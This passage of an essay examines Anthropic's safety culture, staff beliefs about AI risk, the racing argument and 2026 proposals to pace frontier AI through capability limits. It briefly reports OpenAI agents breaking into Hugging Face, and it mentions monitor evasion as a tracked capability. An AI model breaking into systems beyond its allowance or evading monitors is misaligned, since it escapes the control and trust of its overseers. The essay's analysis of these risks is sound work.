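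Fear of reprisal is one possible reason. The former employee who described Anthropic's attitude to power spoke anonymously, as others did, to avoid retaliation from the company. Hubinger, by contrast, was a senior specialist speaking about his own field, as Ray Kidder was when he contradicted Livermore's managers. A new engineer on a product team might not have felt able to write the same post. But an employee could also leave for reasons unrelated to what she is allowed to say. If she has decided that the work is wrong, it would be strange to keep doing it for a salary, even if her colleagues warmly welcomed her objection.

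### Growth and the share offering

When Vendrov arrived, about forty people worked in Anthropic's office. Four years later the company had more than 5,000 employees. Even if all forty had stayed, they would be less than 1% of the staff. Nolan's sources said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Amodei's talks look like a solution to this problem. A co-founder once recruited Vendrov with a private conversation about how to make AI go well, but there are too few co-founders to do that with thousands of people. A video of Amodei is a substitute, but he cannot see which viewers it convinces. It may also make the culture more dependent on him. If he really spends a third or more of his time on the culture, Anthropic has not got very far with what Weber called routinisation, in which rules and offices replace a leader's charisma.

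Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Daniela Amodei joked from the stage that morning that Anthropic was an unusual company that some might call weird, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but by 28 November it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the end of the first day could therefore have lost about $400,000 in little over a week.

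That is a mild version of the interview question about the stock going to zero. Employees can blame the market for a fall like this, so it doesn't test their answers well. A fall that Anthropic caused itself, for example by holding back a profitable model, would be a harder test. A researcher who argued for the delay could then look up how much money her colleagues had lost, and she would notice the loss even if nobody threatened her.

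Success may also encourage the wrong kind of confidence. Anthropic told investors that its revenue had risen by 50% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. This is good evidence for part of the founding argument, that a company can warn people about its own product and still sell it. Employees can see this part of the mission working, but it matters less than controlling an AI much more capable than people. Revenue isn't evidence that the company can do that. Livermore's scientists had a similar difficulty, since a successful test gave them evidence about physics but not about deterrence.

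### The break with safety advocates

For most of its history Anthropic counted researchers and campaigners who worry about AI among its closest allies, but by the time of the share offering some prominent ones had turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the first day of trading more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Coxon spoke at the protest.

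One cause of the break was a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had promised not to continue training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Earlier in 2026 it dropped the promise, blaming competitive pressure and the lack of regulation. The change also affects the value of the culture interview, because interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic stopped for safety reasons when the company had removed a commitment that might have forced it to.

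Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, drew up a longer list of complaints in October. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft law that would have overridden significant parts of state AI regulation. He also quoted Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark condenses the third step in the founding argument, but it could justify almost anything that keeps the company in first place.

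In a long reply, Amodei called Calvin's comments constructive and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. He conceded that some of the examples were mistakes but, according to Mowshowitz, defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He then listed decisions that he said had been good for safety and very costly for business. These included support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular, strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models, a delay to a powerful model, and a dispute with the US military.

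A list like this is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks Anthropic is only pretending. But it is unclear whether these decisions reduced Anthropic's revenue overall, since Mills notes that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States after the dispute with the military. The sacrifices also do not answer Adler or Coxon, who could accept that Anthropic is sincere and still think it reckless. Mowshowitz, who admires much of what the company does, writes that it can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough.

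The quarrel probably matters more to staff than an ordinary dispute with critics would, because many early employees came from the community that is now protesting outside. They used to take its approval as independent evidence that they were doing the right thing. Some may now rely more on one another, as Livermore's Christians relied on their local churches when national ones condemned the bomb. Others may find it easier to consider that the company should stop after hearing it from an old friend than after any number of talks.

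Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. On the day of the share offering, Amodei went further and promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as necessary to be confident they were safe and would remain under human control. An employee who thinks a model is not ready can now quote the chief executive's promise to investors, although he did not say how confident the company has to be or who decides.

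## Whether the mission explains what AI staff believe

Many people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, believe that AI will soon do most AI research by itself and that people could lose control of what it builds. Practices such as burning effigies and Dario Vision Quests could suggest that their employers persuaded them. Staff might also believe this because they see better evidence than outsiders do, or because people who already believed it were the ones who applied.

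### Evidence, selection and persuasion

AI staff do see advances before outsiders. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and in that time its researchers knew something about AI that most professors did not.

Selection can also make a belief common among a lab's staff without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one AI researcher in ten expects AI to automate AI research soon, and these researchers are ten times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Ten of them will join for every nine others, so 53% of the new staff will hold a belief that only 10% of the profession shares.

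Persuasion is the explanation that fits normative control. All three can operate on the same person, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | New hires | Staff after two years | People who have left | Outsiders given the same access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | Think much as other researchers do | Have changed their minds after striking results, in whichever direction the results pointed | Keep their beliefs until their knowledge is out of date | Come to agree with staff |
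| Selection | Already believe | Have hardly changed | Keep their beliefs | Keep their own views |
| Persuasion | Believe less than their colleagues | Have moved towards their employer's version, whatever the results | Drift away from it | Keep their own views, unless they also join in the culture |

To tell these apart, researchers would need to question the same people when they accept the job, a year or two later, and after they leave, along with similar people who turned the job down. Studying how employees talk at work would not be enough, since they can learn to sound like colleagues whose values they don't share.

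It may soon be possible to check the last column. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They will see much of the evidence but will not depend on Anthropic for shares or promotion. It would be informative if their views moved towards those of the staff, although people who choose to evaluate dangerous AI were probably already worried about it.

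### What 25 researchers said about one another

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) directly compared lab and university researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked about AI that automates AI research and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one until the process no longer needs people.

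Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. They disagreed more about how AI would reach that point. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and also remember the objections of the time, which "just turned out to be false". Another lab researcher found academics less informed than many politicians. Sceptics said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Lab researchers themselves said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for labs, and that their leaders bring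 up self-improving AI and encourage staff to think about it.

They also described pressure at universities. One professor said academics assume that a person who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But a lab researcher said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI discussed such questions at work. If these accounts are typical, the danger of self-improving AI was easier to talk about at a frontier lab than in a university department, and some academics may have sounded more sceptical than they were.

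The study can't establish which explanation is right, because it recorded each person's views only once. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the work. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants into the positions shown in the charts. There were seven lab researchers and nine academics, so replacing one or two people could have noticeably changed a comparison.

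A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies just wanted to make some money. This counts against the idea that the evidence AI staff see fully explains their beliefs. Engineers at Chinese companies also watch models improve, so if that were enough, more of them should share Silicon Valley's expectations. But the remark is one person's impression, based partly on social media reactions, and the engineers may have been watching weaker models.

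### What happened after the interviews

Events since then have mostly supported the lab researchers' views. Participants broadly agreed that AI would first become very good at coding and then begin to speed up AI research. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The warning that AI might pursue aims nobody had given it also looked less like a product of lab culture after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

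Some AI staff were surprised by how fast AI improved. If lab culture had simply inflated their expectations, they should have been disappointed. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement of July 2026. His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her no matter how often she raised her predictions.

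This strongly supports the evidence explanation, at least for beliefs about what AI can do. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since people can reach a correct belief through a friend, a novel or a persuasive boss. No one has yet seen an intelligence explosion that runs without people, or learned whether much more capable AI can be kept under control. And no laboratory result could show that a researcher's own employer should be the one building such AI. That belief depends on an argument about rivals, and a company's culture has much more room to influence what its staff think of that argument.

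### What signatures reveal about staff

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is useful evidence of opinion inside the labs because employees of several companies signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It began with 1,171 signatures, and Willison later put the total at 1,324. Signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

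Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints figures from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. The results were 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory. But LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the figure of about 4,500 that other reports give for 2026. With the smaller figure, OpenAI's share would be nearly 8%, and most of its apparent gap with Anthropic would disappear.

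A low share does not mean that most staff disagreed. Some may not have heard about the statement in time, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Others may have found it too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the signers were "softpedaling" a level of danger at which engineers would immediately close a bridge. Still, about nine in ten of Anthropic's employees did not sign a statement that their chief executive had signed and their company endorsed. At OpenAI in November 2023, about 97% signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so whatever pressure produced that result was evidently much weaker at Anthropic in this case.

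Signing the statement was also fairly safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The signatures are therefore little evidence of whether staff feel free to raise concerns their employer would dislike. An ordinary survey might not show this either, since worried employees may not trust a promise of anonymity.

Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment to measure opinions that people may not want to admit. They would give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, such as "my company should stop training more capable models". If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of staff would agree with the fifth statement, but nobody would have revealed their own answer. Researchers could use a second list to estimate how many would say so to their manager. The difference between the two results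 would estimate how many staff hold this view but would not tell their manager.

### The argument from competition

The usual case for working at a frontier lab is that powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should lead, and leading requires racing, so stopping would be irresponsible. Anthropic's founding argument is one version of this case. Its parts should be considered separately because staff seem to argue about some much more than others.

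*Powerful AI is coming anyway.* Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defended this premise well in *Governance of superintelligence*. They argued that the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The premise also combines a claim about whether powerful AI will arrive with a claim about when. Its arrival might be certain even if the date depends heavily on a few companies, and the date matters a great deal if safety research needs time. Staff now openly dispute the date. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the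 world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

*Careful developers should lead.* *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends this view mainly by arguing that good practices spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but this is a plausible way for one firm to influence others, and the recruits could confirm or deny his account.

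The best criticism is that every lab can believe it is the most careful. If three companies each race for that reason, at least two are mistaken, and all three are still racing. Karpf adds that when Amodei offered his plan for the industry, his company was winning and preparing to sell shares. Current staff seem largely to assume that their own company is careful enough. People who stop believing this have a good reason to leave, as Coxon did, so those who remain will mostly agree with it.

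*Leading requires racing.* A lab that falls behind loses revenue, recruits and influence, and it can't study the most capable models. The last point has some force. Amodei says that trying to make AI safe with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that his race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. His account therefore implies that a lab could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence. Staff debate the need to race more than any other premise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go, and quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for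 much longer.

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. In an invented example, two equally good labs care only about how the future turns out. Each scores it 100 if it leads, 80 if its rival leads and 0 if AI causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. A lab that races alone is sure to lead, and otherwise each has an even chance. If both slow down, each lab's expected score is 98% of 90 (the average of 100 and 80), or about 88.

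| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 88 | 75 |
| Lab races | 94 | 81 |

Racing gives the lab a higher score in both columns, so both labs race and get 81 when they could have had 88, even though neither is greedy. If each lab scored its rival's lead at 95 instead of 80, slowing down would be the better choice in both columns, by 96 to 94 if the rival slows down and by 89 to 88 if it races.

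In this example, the race depends on how much worse a lab thinks the world would be if its rival led. A culture can encourage distrust of a rival without teaching staff anything false about AI. The jokes at Anthropic about Altman, and Coxon's complaint about paranoia, are therefore more relevant to safety than they first appear.

The argument concludes that it would be irresponsible to stop, but its premises, even if true, count only against stopping alone. *Pacing the Frontier* accepts that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down by itself, and concludes that governments should help companies do it together. Amodei's best defence of continuing is that a pause could let authoritarian states build AI first and would delay its benefits. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe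 that AI could not be built safely. His conclusion therefore also depends on the labs learning to control AI in time. Hubinger put that premise in doubt when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

### Whether staff can think about slowing down

Lab leaders have proposed ways to slow AI development since June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that slowing down is unthinkable inside the labs. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training. In November, he outlined legislation that would include speed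 limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Altman and Brockman went further in one respect. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they signed on 30 November, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argued people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This view is hard to reconcile with the belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

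The proposal needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026) had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if there were eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that researchers usually plot, and a lower loss means better predictions. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

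Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. For example, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

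Kaplan also warned that companies could make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could manage without the letter Z. A company could presumably neglect that letter in training, which would make its model worse at predicting ordinary text but nearly as useful. Kaplan's remaining worry was that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research.

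This is a detailed technical disagreement between two competitors about how to slow themselves down. Altman has also taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. People at these companies can therefore consider and discuss slowing down, provided that everyone slows down together. Stopping alone has much less support. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. An employee does not need much courage to favour pacing once the chief executive has published essays about it. Carroll's mention of an indefinite ban is better evidence of free speech, because it went beyond what his employer had proposed.

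### What would show that the proposals are more than talk

Some of the people who made these statements have already made real but small concessions. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. None of these concessions requires a company to delay training a model.

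A company's use of its computers would be harder to fake. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and disclose how they divide their computing power. In their example, pacing cuts the share used for research on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes 51%. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If so, outsiders could easily detect a change as large as the one in the example. Such a change would also show that a company can slow its research while still earning money.

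The choice of limit also matters, because a leading company might gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking, and each company may sincerely prefer a measure that would stop its rivals first. A lab would be more convincing if it accepted a limit that stopped its own next model while a competitor released one. OpenAI's proposal lets limits loosen as confidence in safety grows, so it would also matter whether that confidence is judged by people who don't profit from the next model.

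Sooner or later, an employee will say that a model has reached the limit, at a time when the company badly wants to train the next one. Staff could watch how their company treats her. If her managers stop to check, and she still has good projects and friends at work a year later, her colleagues will have reason to believe the essays.
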